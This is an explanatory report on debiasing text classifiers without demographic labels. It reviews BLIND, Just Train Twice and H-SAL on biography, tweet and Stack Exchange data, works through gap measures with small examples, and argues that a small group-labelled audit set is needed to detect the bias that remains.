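# Checking debiased NLP models with a small set of demographically labelled examples

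## What is debiasing without demographic labels, and why does it need an audit?

Debiasing means changing a machine-learning model so that its errors fall more evenly across social groups. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, researchers often debias text classifiers, which are models that assign each text to one of a fixed list of categories, such as occupations or sentiments. Most debiasing methods require every training text to be labelled with the demographic group of its author or subject. Since at least 2019, researchers have also built methods that do not need these labels. These methods are easier to apply, because the labels are usually missing, but someone who does not know which texts concern women and which concern men cannot check whether the debiased model works equally well for both.

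In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. One of these, a simple model that used only the set of words in the text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool even more male than the data. When the researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", accuracy stayed about the same and the differences between men and women shrank, but they remained large for some occupations. The remaining words still gave clues to gender. A separate classifier could guess gender correctly from the cleaned biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, depending on its design, where chance gives 50%.

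### The measures, on a small example

In this case the occupation is the *task label*, the answer that the model learns to predict. The gender of the person described is the *group label*, a record of which demographic group an example belongs to. *Label-free debiasing* means training or editing a model to reduce social bias without group labels. Despite the name, these methods still use task labels.

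The counts below are invented, except that the surgeon row reproduces the two percentages above.

| Occupation | Women: correct / total | Men: correct / total |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 109 / 200 | 142 / 200 |
| Nurse | 170 / 200 | 150 / 200 |
| Professor | 180 / 200 | 180 / 200 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of examples of a class that the model assigns to that class. For women surgeons it is 109/200, or 54.5%. A *gap* is the difference between two groups in a performance measure, in percentage points. The TPR gap disadvantages women by 16.5 points for surgeons and men by 10 points for nurses. Across the 28 occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the gap likewise tended to disadvantage whichever gender was rarer in the occupation, with a correlation of 0.85 for the simple model.

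Positive and negative gaps cancel in a plain average. Here the average is (−16.5 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about −2 points, which makes the model look nearly fair. The *RMS TPR gap* (for "root mean square") avoids this by squaring each class's gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives √((16.5² + 10² + 0²) / 3), or 11.1 points. Squaring also makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, took the measure from Romanov and colleagues (2019), whose *What's in a Name?* presented an early label-free method for the same biographies. *Null It Out* reports an RMS TPR gap of 18.4 points, before any debiasing, for an occupation classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

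*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group for which it is lowest, and it depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If the groups are women and men, the model is right on 459 of 600 women (76.5%) and 472 of 600 men (78.7%), so the worst-group accuracy is 76.5%, barely below the overall 77.6%. If each combination of gender and occupation is a group, the worst group is women surgeons, at 54.5%. Only the finer grouping reveals the problem in this example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses groups of this finer kind.

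### Why group labels are usually missing

Text rarely comes with a record of who wrote it or whom it describes. Social media services hold little reliable information about the people who write on them, many of whom use names that are plainly not real. Adding group labels afterwards takes work. Liu and colleagues point out that to study whether a filter for toxic comments is unfair to particular groups, somebody has to label every comment with all the demographic identities it mentions.

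Companies face further obstacles. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them for-profit technology companies. Almost every participant said that getting access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Firms that collected their own data generally had gender and age. Few outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had data on race, although participants in every field thought it important. One reason is that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives special protection to data about race but not to data about gender or age. Another is that firms tend to collect only what a product needs, and requests for demographic data often stalled over whether anyone needed it. Outside consultants and firms that sell software to other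 firms had very little sensitive data of any kind. Yet the common fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, all required demographic data as input.

Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) found in *Awareness in Practice* that legal requirements and company practices were "highly inconsistent across domains". They warned that techniques for reducing bias might never be used in practice if companies could not or would not gather demographic data. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, extends the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and reduce bias, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised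 data, would not be enough. These conditions seem easier to meet for a small test set than for an entire training set.

### What nobody can see without group labels

Label-free debiasing gets around the shortage of demographic labels during training but not during evaluation. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that the standard measures of fairness between groups need demographic information at both stages.

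The table shows why. Suppose the gender of each surgeon is lost, and the auditor knows only that half of the 400 are women and that the model got 251 right. That total could mean 125 correct answers for women and 126 for men, a gap of half a percentage point, or 51 for women and 200 for men, a gap of 74.5 points. A label-free method therefore gives its user no measure, during training or after it, of the *residual bias*, the gap that remains in the population after debiasing.

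Researchers who publish such methods test them on datasets that do have group labels, which they withhold from the method and use for evaluation. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) did this with *BLIND*, which gives less weight to training texts on which a second model can predict whether the main model will be right. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*. Their method removes from a model's internal representation of a text the directions that vary together with the writer's self-description, and they use the group labels only to evaluate it and to run rival methods that need them. A company with no group labels, the intended user of these methods, cannot run such a test and can only hope that results from other people's data carry over to its own.

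### The two datasets behind most of the evidence

Much of what researchers know about label-free debiasing of text classifiers comes from two datasets and from classifiers built on older language models. Orgad and Belinkov, for example, tested their method on BERT and on DeBERTa, a model from 2020. The first dataset is a set of biographies built by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They searched web pages collected between 2014 and 2018 for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The task label is the occupation in the first sentence, and the model is given only the rest of the biography. The group label is gender, inferred from pronouns. Since people usually write such biographies themselves or know the person they write about, the pronoun probably matches the subject's gender identity, though the labels cover only women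 and men. The classes are very uneven, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors.

The second collection consists of tweets, and its group labels are weaker. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, took 59.2 million tweets with location data and looked up the racial composition of each tweet's neighbourhood, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They then fitted a statistical model that links words to these figures. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, selected tweets that the model had assigned to African American English or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as proxies for Black and white writers. They based the task label, positive or negative, on the emojis in each tweet, which they removed from the text.

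Orgad and Belinkov use 100,000 of these tweets. Half are positive and half are in African American English, but they set up the training data so that 70% of the positive tweets are in African American English, which lets a model use dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment. *Null It Out* varied this share and found a TPR gap of 19 points when both dialects were equally common in each class and 45 points when the share reached 80%.

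A group label guessed from something else, such as a dialect or a name, is a *proxy label*. Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy", and they stress that not all African Americans speak African American English and that not all of its speakers are African American. A gap on the tweet data is therefore a gap between dialects, and it is little evidence of how a classifier treats Black authors who write in standard English. The words of a tweet also helped to determine its group label, which complicates the test because the classifier takes those same words as its input.

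Work from 2026 has added other text but still needs proxies. Shao and colleagues built a benchmark from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and tested more recent language models on it. The task is to predict whether an answer is helpful. They assigned the benchmark's gender labels by matching users' display names against lists of baby names from England and Wales.

### The proposal, and two uses of a small labelled set

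In the ethics statement of *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov warn that debiasing can create "a false sense of confidence", and that the danger is greater without demographic information because remaining bias is harder to discover. Bias may well remain, since a method can shrink a gap only partly, or on one task and not on another. They ask users to think about who might be harmed, choose fairness measures accordingly, and collect "a small validation set with demographic annotations" to verify that the system works as expected. The earlier *Null It Out*, whose method does use group labels, also states that "the burden of verification remains on the user".

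The recommendation is one sentence long and gives no size for the set. The size would depend at least on the *tolerance*, the largest gap the auditor decides in advance to accept, and the *power* of the test, the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if one exists.

In machine learning, "validation set" usually means held-out data that developers use to choose settings or pick among candidate models. In this report, such data are called a *tuning set*, whether or not they have group labels. Orgad and Belinkov describe a different purpose, which is to find out how a finished model behaves. An *audit set* has both task labels and group labels and is used only for that purpose.

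Many methods that count as label-free during training rely on group labels for tuning. *Just Train Twice* trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. When Liu and colleagues chose the extra weight and the first model's training time by worst-group accuracy on a tuning set with group labels, the final model reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on a task of classifying photographs of birds. When they chose by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, it reached 62.5%. On a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%. These are image tasks, but the drops are so large that it is hard to assume text models would avoid them. Few labels may be enough for tuning. On the bird task, 119 labelled images worked as well as the full tuning set, though with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.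 These results do not carry over to auditing, because an audit has to measure the size of the gap, while tuning only has to rank a good candidate above bad ones.

A developer cannot use the same examples both to choose a version of a model and to get a fair estimate of its gap. Suppose that twenty versions all have a true gap of 10 points, and that chance in a small set shifts each measured gap by around 5 points, independently. The lowest of the twenty measurements will be below 1 point on average. A developer who picks that version and reports its measured gap will claim that the model is nearly unbiased, although it is as biased as the other nineteen. When real versions are tested on the same examples, their measurement errors tend to be correlated, which reduces this effect but does not reverse it.

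Orgad and Belinkov tuned *BLIND* without group labels. They tried twenty combinations of two settings and chose the most aggressive debiasing that still kept 95% of the best accuracy. A user who follows this rule can save every group-labelled example for the audit, though results from *Just Train Twice* suggest that the model may be worse. However, *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning methods meant to perform well on many groups at once, found that when validation data are scarce, the loss on the worst group is so noisy that tuning by overall loss often works better. That is a reason to use all of a small labelled set for the audit.

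## How can training reduce bias without knowing anyone's group?

A training method that has no group labels must use something else in the data as a substitute. BLIND and *Just Train Twice* (JTT) use the model's right and wrong answers, while H-SAL, which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses what people write about themselves. In each case the developer assumes that the substitute is related to the groups that matter, and bias remains where that assumption is wrong.

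### Why errors can stand in for group labels

BLIND and JTT treat social bias as a kind of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. In the tweet data, dialect is a shortcut for sentiment. A model that uses it does well on tweets that fit the pattern and badly on the others.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when neural networks pick up shortcuts. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which each digit almost always appeared in its own colour. Networks trained to name the digit were right on only 50% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for networks trained on unbiased images. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, accuracy stayed near 100%. Nam and colleagues concluded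 that a network relies on a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the task. They also found that the network learns such a shortcut first. Early in training, the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, drops quickly on images in which the digit has its usual colour and rises on the rest.

If the same holds for text, a classifier's early errors should mostly be on people who do not fit the shortcut. But colour predicts the digit almost perfectly in these images, and gender is a much weaker predictor of occupation.

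### BLIND gives predictable texts less weight

Orgad and Belinkov attach a second, much smaller model to the classifier and train the two together. Each training text goes through four steps:

1. The main model converts the text into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and computes from it a probability for each task label.
2. The *success detector*, a single linear layer, takes the same representation and estimates the probability that the main model's answer is right. It does not receive the task label.
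3. Let d be the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, which is success if the main model was right and failure if it was wrong.
4. The training program multiplies the main model's loss on this text by (1 − d)^γ.

If p is the probability that the main model gives to the correct task label, the full formula is

loss = −(1 − d)^γ × log p

The setting γ (gamma) controls how much the weights differ, and a γ of 0 gives ordinary training. The table shows three invented texts with γ at 2.

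| Main model's answer | Detector's probability of success | d | Weight (1 − d)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Right | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2025 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The second text counts 81 times as much as the first, and the third 324 times as much. The second would count 9 times as much as the first if γ were 1, and about 6,600 times as much if γ were 4. The temperature t softens the detector's probabilities before they enter the formula. At a temperature of 2, the 0.95 becomes 0.81 and the 0.55 becomes 0.53, so the second text counts about 6.5 times as much as the first instead of 81.

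BLIND assumes that if the detector can predict the main model's success on a text without knowing the task, the text must contain a simple cue, and that simple cues are usually biased. The second assumption is doubtful. A biography that mentions performing heart operations is easy to classify for a good reason, but BLIND reduces its weight in training just as it does for a biography that is easy because of a pronoun. When easy texts are not biased, BLIND reduces accuracy without improving fairness.

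*Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024) similarly criticises BLIND and JTT for weighting examples by difficulty rather than addressing social bias directly. Belinkov also co-wrote the BLIND paper. The 2024 method compares each training text with prototype sentences, such as "This biography is about a man" and a counterpart about a woman, and adds a penalty to the loss when the text's representation is closer to one than to the other. No training text needs a group label, but the developer has to name the groups in advance, which BLIND does not require.

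### What the success detector does in practice

Orgad and Belinkov count a text as penalised when d is above 0.5. With BERT as the main model, the detector penalised 94% of the tweets and 95% of the biographies that the main model got right, but only 22% and 33% of those it got wrong. It predicted success for most texts, including most of the failures. Its accuracy was 76% on tweets and 85% on biographies. Always predicting success would have scored about 76% and 83%, because the main model was right that often. In practice, BLIND therefore comes close to a simple rule of taking weight away from texts the model already gets right and leaving it on the errors.

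The same analysis can show whether the success detector picks out the texts that matter, here tweets whose dialect is easy to recognise. Orgad and Belinkov trained a second detector to predict the group label. On tweets, it penalised 73% of the main model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, compared with 94% and 22% for the success detector. If the two detectors were unrelated, their penalties would overlap on 69% of the right answers (94% × 73%) and 15% of the wrong ones (22% × 70%). The reported overlaps are also 69% and 15%, so there is no sign here that the success detector favours such tweets, although a cutoff at 0.5 hides differences in confidence that affect the weights.

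As γ increased, gender and dialect became harder to extract from the main model's representation. A control version, whose detector was trained on random labels, performed no differently from an ordinary classifier, so BLIND's effect does not come from uneven weights alone. BLIND seems to weaken group information, but probably not by finding the texts that contain most of it.

### Choosing BLIND's settings blindly

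Orgad and Belinkov tried twenty combinations of settings, pairing a γ of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with a temperature of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Among those that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy, they chose the highest γ and the lowest temperature. The ordinary BERT classifier was right on 86.4% of biographies, so the minimum was about 82.1%, and the BLIND models reached 82.6%. Iskander and colleagues use the same rule for their own method, but require at least 97% of the best accuracy.

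The rule depends on a pattern that Orgad and Belinkov saw in their two datasets, where more aggressive settings lowered both bias and accuracy until the model could no longer learn the task. They needed group labels to see this pattern, so a user with new data and without group labels has to assume it holds.

Their experiments also needed group labels to balance the validation data so that each class had the same mix of groups. A user with ordinary, unbalanced data would probably end up with milder debiasing. The shortcut still helps accuracy in such data, so giving it up lowers accuracy more, and the accuracy floor rules out aggressive settings sooner.

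### Just Train Twice gives errors more weight

The training examples that JTT's first model gets wrong form the error set. In the second round of training, every example in the error set appears λ (lambda) times:

loss = λ × (sum of losses over the error set) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

The first round has to stop early, because a large network trained for long enough fits nearly all its training data and leaves few errors to collect. On the bird photographs, where a land or water background is the shortcut, Liu and colleagues got good results when the first round lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse results when it was much shorter or longer.

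The assumption is that the errors come mostly from people whom the shortcut disadvantages. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, worked out when this is true for a task with two classes. Let ρ (rho) be the share of examples in which the shortcut points to the right label, and let ε (epsilon) be the probability that the first model departs from the shortcut. The minority, meaning the examples that go against the shortcut, then makes up this share of the error set:

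(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For the bird photographs, ρ is set at 0.95 and ε at 0.02. Errors on the minority are then 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9% of all the data, and errors on the majority are 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. The minority therefore makes up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors.

Real error sets are less pure, because no real first model relies on the shortcut completely. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land, the worst group, made up 1.2% of the photographs and 19% of the error set. Landbirds on water were about seven times as common in the error set as in the data. Together, these two minority groups made up about 46% of the errors. Most of the other errors were waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model missed these because waterbirds are rare in the training data. The error set therefore includes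 examples from rare classes as well as disadvantaged groups. This helped here, since removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Results on text were weaker. In MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, about twice its share of the data.

A calculation with the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies suggests that JTT may do little about gender bias. Out of 1,000 surgeons, 146 are women. A first model that recognises 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men would miss about 66 women and 248 men, so women would make up 21% of the errors. If each error appears five times in the second round, women's share of the surgeon examples rises only from 14.6% to 18%, because most of the extra weight goes to men the model missed. This may be why JTT reduced bias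 on tweets but had little effect on biographies in Orgad and Belinkov's tests.

Errors can also come from wrong task labels. If the first model is right and the label is wrong, the example enters the error set, and the second round repeats the wrong label λ times. To find such cases in MultiNLI and in FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, flagged examples whose representations lay unusually far from the rest of their class. In FEVER, 24 of 100 sampled flagged examples had wrong labels, compared with 1 in 100 unflagged ones. In MultiNLI, 10 in 100 flagged examples and 4 in 100 unflagged ones did. One FEVER claim says a 1998 song was released in 1968. It is labelled "supports", though the first model had correctly answered "refutes". Leaving the flagged errors out of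 the second round raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3%, but did not improve it on FEVER. This problem may be worse in the tweet data, because their sentiment labels come from emojis, which people also use ironically.

*Learning from Failure* trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and reweights the examples continuously during training. Each example's weight is L₁ / (L₁ + L₂), where L₁ is the biased network's loss on that example and L₂ is the final network's. The weight is near 1 when the biased network's loss is much higher than the final network's.

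The version of distributionally robust optimisation that Liu and colleagues tested minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the highest loss at each step. In principle, this limits the training loss of every group at least as large as that fraction, whoever belongs to it. But the selection kept changing, and on the bird photographs it sometimes included as little as 20% of the worst group, whereas JTT's fixed error set included nearly 90% of it throughout.

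### H-SAL removes what a text shares with its author's self-description

H-SAL leaves the weights of examples alone and edits the representation of each text after the language model has produced it. Shao and colleagues apply it to Stack Exchange, where many users write an "About Me" text on their profile. Let x be the representation of an answer, together with the title of the question, and h the representation of its author's self-description. Over n answers, the method computes the cross-covariance matrix

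Ω = (1/n) × Σ x hᵀ

When the averages are zero, each entry of Ω measures how far one feature of the answers rises and falls with one feature of the self-descriptions. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in the space of answers that vary most strongly with the self-descriptions. If the matrix U holds the top k of these directions, the edited representation is

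x̂ = x − U Uᵀ x

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, k is 1 and the top direction is (0.6, 0.8). For an answer represented by (2, 1), the component along this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along that direction. The same calculation is applied to every other answer. Shao and colleagues then train a simple linear classifier on the edited representations to predict whether an answer is helpful. Once the directions are known, the method no longer needs self-descriptions, so it also works for users with an empty profile.

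H-SAL relies on the assumption that the information an answer shares with its author's self-description includes the author's group. This fails if self-descriptions do not reflect the group. Suppose men and women write answers in somewhat different styles, but their profiles list only programming languages. The top directions will then concern programming languages, so H-SAL will remove information that may be useful for the task and leave the differences in style.

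Shao and colleagues also prove a condition under which the top direction must be related to the group. Let a be the strongest correlation between answers and self-descriptions, and b the strongest correlation between self-descriptions and the group. In the best case, in which both correlations involve the same aspect of the self-descriptions, the top direction's correlation with the group is at least

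ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a and b both at 0.9, the bound is 0.62. With both at 0.7, it is negative and guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only if a² + b² exceeds 1. In the Stack Exchange data, a classifier predicted gender from self-descriptions with 62% to 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so a would have to be around 0.9 for the bound to guarantee anything about gender. The method may still work when a is lower, but only experiments can show whether it does.

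One attribute that Shao and colleagues study is the user's display name, sorted into five clusters. A classifier given the self-descriptions identified the right cluster only 22% to 40% of the time, and in eleven of twelve tests this was worse than always guessing the largest cluster. Yet H-SAL reduced the gap between the clusters in all four communities tested, so the reduction may have some cause other than removing this attribute. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, which Shao and colleagues take as evidence that H-SAL's directions are specific to bias. But 50 random directions probably contain much less of the variation between texts than the 50 that H-SAL selects, so the control does not show whether H-SAL works by removing group information or by removing a lot of information of any kind.

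Choosing k poses the same problem as choosing γ. Shao and colleagues suggest stopping where the strength of the directions drops sharply or, if there is no such drop, setting a limit on the loss of accuracy. In the example they plot, the strength declines gradually. Their main results use a k of 50 because it gave the strongest debiasing, which can't be known without group labels.

### The bias that is likely to remain

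With BLIND, remaining bias most likely comes from the texts that the main model gets wrong. In 55% of the misclassified tweets and 66% of the misclassified biographies, the group was easy to predict from the representation, but the success detector imposed no penalty. These texts keep much of their weight, so the model can still learn links between group and task label from them. Orgad and Belinkov think this may be why the version of their method that uses group labels reduced bias more. If so, the remaining gaps should be largest in classes that are hard to tell apart.

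JTT tends to leave a gap when the disadvantaged group accounts for only a small part of a class's errors, as with the surgeons. It also misses bias that lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer. If the first model gives "surgeon" a probability of 51% for a woman and 95% for a similar man, both predictions count as correct and neither example gains weight, even though a slightly different biography could cause the model to misclassify the woman.

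H-SAL does not remove cues that have no counterpart in self-descriptions, or cues that appear only in combinations of features. The linear classifier in these experiments can make little use of such combinations, but a more complex classifier trained on the same edited representations might recover some of the group information.

Knowing the groups would not solve every problem, because a gap between two groups can have a cause other than group membership. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray diagnosis model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. The model had learned to use chest drains and electrode wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in images of men and women. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the difference between the sexes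 disappeared. In the paper's own experiments on images and online comments, debiasing with badly chosen groups could leave a model worse than no debiasing at all.

Label-free methods have an advantage here because they can in principle weaken a shortcut of this kind without anyone naming it. But BLIND and JTT also sort examples into groups, according to whether the model was right, and H-SAL selects directions using what users write about themselves. How well these groups or directions match the cause of a particular gap depends on the dataset and can differ between classes, so a label-free method may close the gap for one occupation and leave it almost unchanged for another.

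## How much bias remains, and why can it go unnoticed?

BLIND, JTT and H-SAL often left much of the original gap between groups in published tests on text, and sometimes did not shrink it at all. A developer without group labels would usually have seen only a small drop in overall accuracy, which can happen whether or not the debiasing works.

### BLIND on tweets and biographies

Orgad and Belinkov trained each model five times and reported the averages. The table gives their results for BERT, with gaps in percentage points. One row shows a variant of BLIND that needs group labels because its second model predicts the group instead of the main model's success.

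| Training method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: RMS TPR gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 26.7 | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 24.0 | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| Variant with group labels | 76.2% | 12.4 | 83.4% | 12.2 |
| JTT | 76.7% | 19.4 | 84.6% | 13.6 |
| Names, pronouns and titles deleted | not tested | not tested | 86.3% | 12.3 |

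On tweets, BLIND with DeBERTa reduced the root-mean-square (RMS) TPR gap from 27.0 to 24.3 points, about a fifth of the reduction that the variant with group labels achieved. The remaining 24.3 points are the RMS of two gaps, one for each sentiment. These two gaps add up to about 40 points, so they must be roughly 33 and 7. The debiased model therefore still recognised one of the sentiments about 33 points more often in one dialect than in the other.

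On biographies, neither BLIND nor JTT reduced BERT's gap. DeBERTa's gap was 12.3 points with BLIND and 13.4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deleting names, pronouns and titles worked better than BLIND with both models and reduced accuracy less. Deletion needs no group labels, but the developer has to know beforehand that gender is the concern. With BERT, combining BLIND and deletion gave a gap of 13.2 points, larger than the gap with deletion alone.

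The control version of BLIND, whose detector was trained on random labels, should show whether the benefit comes from finding predictable texts. On tweets, the evidence that it does is weak, and the published figures conflict. For the BERT control, the main results list an RMS TPR gap of 48.0 points, while the appendix lists 25.3. The 48.0 is probably a mistake. It is close to the sum of the ordinary model's two gaps (47.2), and a sum of 48.0 would correspond to an RMS of about 27. For the DeBERTa control, the main results list 25.3, while the appendix lists 24.3, the same as for BLIND itself. All four figures in the DeBERTa control row of the main results also appear in the appendix under BERT, so the rows seem to be mixed up.

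Depending on which figures are right, BLIND beat its control by 1 to 3 points with BERT and by 0 to 1 point with DeBERTa. The five DeBERTa control runs had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a difference of 1 point or less could easily be due to chance. Orgad and Belinkov found that BLIND differed significantly from ordinary training and the control did not, but this does not establish that BLIND differed from the control. Part of BLIND's small effect on tweets may come from reweighting texts in any way.

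### Just Train Twice on text

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The groups in MultiNLI are not demographic, because they depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation. CivilComments contains online comments labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic". Its 16 groups combine this label with a mention of one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or LGBTQ. The comparison includes *group DRO*, which uses group labels during training to minimise the loss of the worst group.

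| Training method | MultiNLI: average accuracy | MultiNLI: worst group | CivilComments: average accuracy | CivilComments: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

JTT achieved 48% of group DRO's improvement on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is less impressive than it looks, because group DRO cannot handle the dataset's 16 overlapping groups and had to use four broader ones. Liu and colleagues also note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training did about as well as group DRO. After JTT, accuracy on the worst CivilComments group was still 22 points below the average.

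Liu and colleagues tuned every method in this table on validation data with group labels. The results therefore apply to a developer who has a labelled set and uses it for tuning.

### H-SAL on Stack Exchange

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL with BERT and two newer language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared it with removing 50 random directions. The table shows averages over the three models. For country, which has five groups, the gap for each class is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates. With two groups, this equals the ordinary gap between their rates.

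| Groups and community | Gap before | Gap after random removal | Gap after H-SAL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% | 54.3% |
| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 65.1% |
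| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 57.1% |
| Country, Super User | 7.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 57.8% |

H-SAL worked well for country in three of the four communities. It did even better for reputation, the score the site gives its users, reducing the gap from 8.6 to 0.3 points on Stack Overflow and from 11.8 to 1.7 on Mathematics. Reputation measures status on the site, however, so these results are little evidence of how well H-SAL works for demographic groups.

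There is hardly any evidence that H-SAL changed the gender gap. The gap on Stack Overflow rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points, but when Shao and colleagues resampled the test answers a thousand times, 95% of the resampled gaps lay between 0.5 and 6.6 points before H-SAL and between 0.9 and 7.1 after it. The rise is well within sampling noise, as are the decreases in the other communities. On Super User, for example, the test data contain only 188 answers from each gender, and the ranges are 4.7 to 22.3 points before and 4.2 to 21.5 after. The classifiers in the gender tests are also poor, with accuracies of 52% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

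Averaging over models hides some failures. On the English community, H-SAL cut the country gap for BERT from 13.0 to 6.3 points but increased it for Llama from 6.5 to 10.9. The average of 9.4 across the three models describes none of them very well, so a developer who uses one model needs the result for that model.

Shao and colleagues conclude that H-SAL often matches or beats SAL, the version that uses group labels. But in their main comparison, H-SAL removes 50 directions, while SAL removes only as many as there are groups. When both removed 50, SAL was more accurate and left a gender gap of 4.8 points on Super User and 5.4 on English, about half of what H-SAL left. The researchers treat this as a side experiment because the group label determines only the first few of SAL's directions. The result still suggests that some of H-SAL's advantage in the main comparison comes from removing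 more directions.

### Overall accuracy does not show the gap

A small group has almost no influence on average accuracy. In CivilComments, the worst group makes up 0.9% of the training data. If its share of the test data is similar, JTT's improvement of 11.9 points on this group adds only about 0.1 point to the average. The average fell by 1.5 points, from 92.6% with ordinary training to 91.1% with JTT, because JTT made more errors on other comments. Someone who saw only these averages would choose ordinary training.

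Average accuracy can also rise while a large gap remains. With DeBERTa on tweets, BLIND had an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary training. Judged by accuracy alone, BLIND seems to have no downside, but a 24-point gap remained.

Debiasing software can be easy to apply without providing an easy way to check the result. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods for language models, includes BLIND. The package's example trains a BLIND model on film reviews and then prints the standard evaluation, which does not compare groups and could not, because the reviews have no group labels.

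The package's documentation also describes BLIND's weights differently from the original paper. In the paper, a text loses weight when the detector correctly predicts whether the main model will succeed or fail. In the documentation, it loses weight whenever the detector expects success. If γ is 2 and the detector gives a 90% probability of success to a text that the main model gets wrong, the text's weight is 0.81 under the original formula and 0.01 under the documented one. The documented formula would therefore largely remove from training the surprising errors that the original keeps. The code may well follow the original, but if it doesn't, a user would have trouble noticing from overall accuracy.

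### Tuning without group labels can undo the benefit

JTT depends heavily on its settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on the bird photographs and 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. *Learning from Failure* dropped even more, from 78.0% to 44.1% on birds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on celebrities. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and weaker regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). With such settings, a model can fit nearly every training example, including those with extra weight, so the extra weight has little effect.

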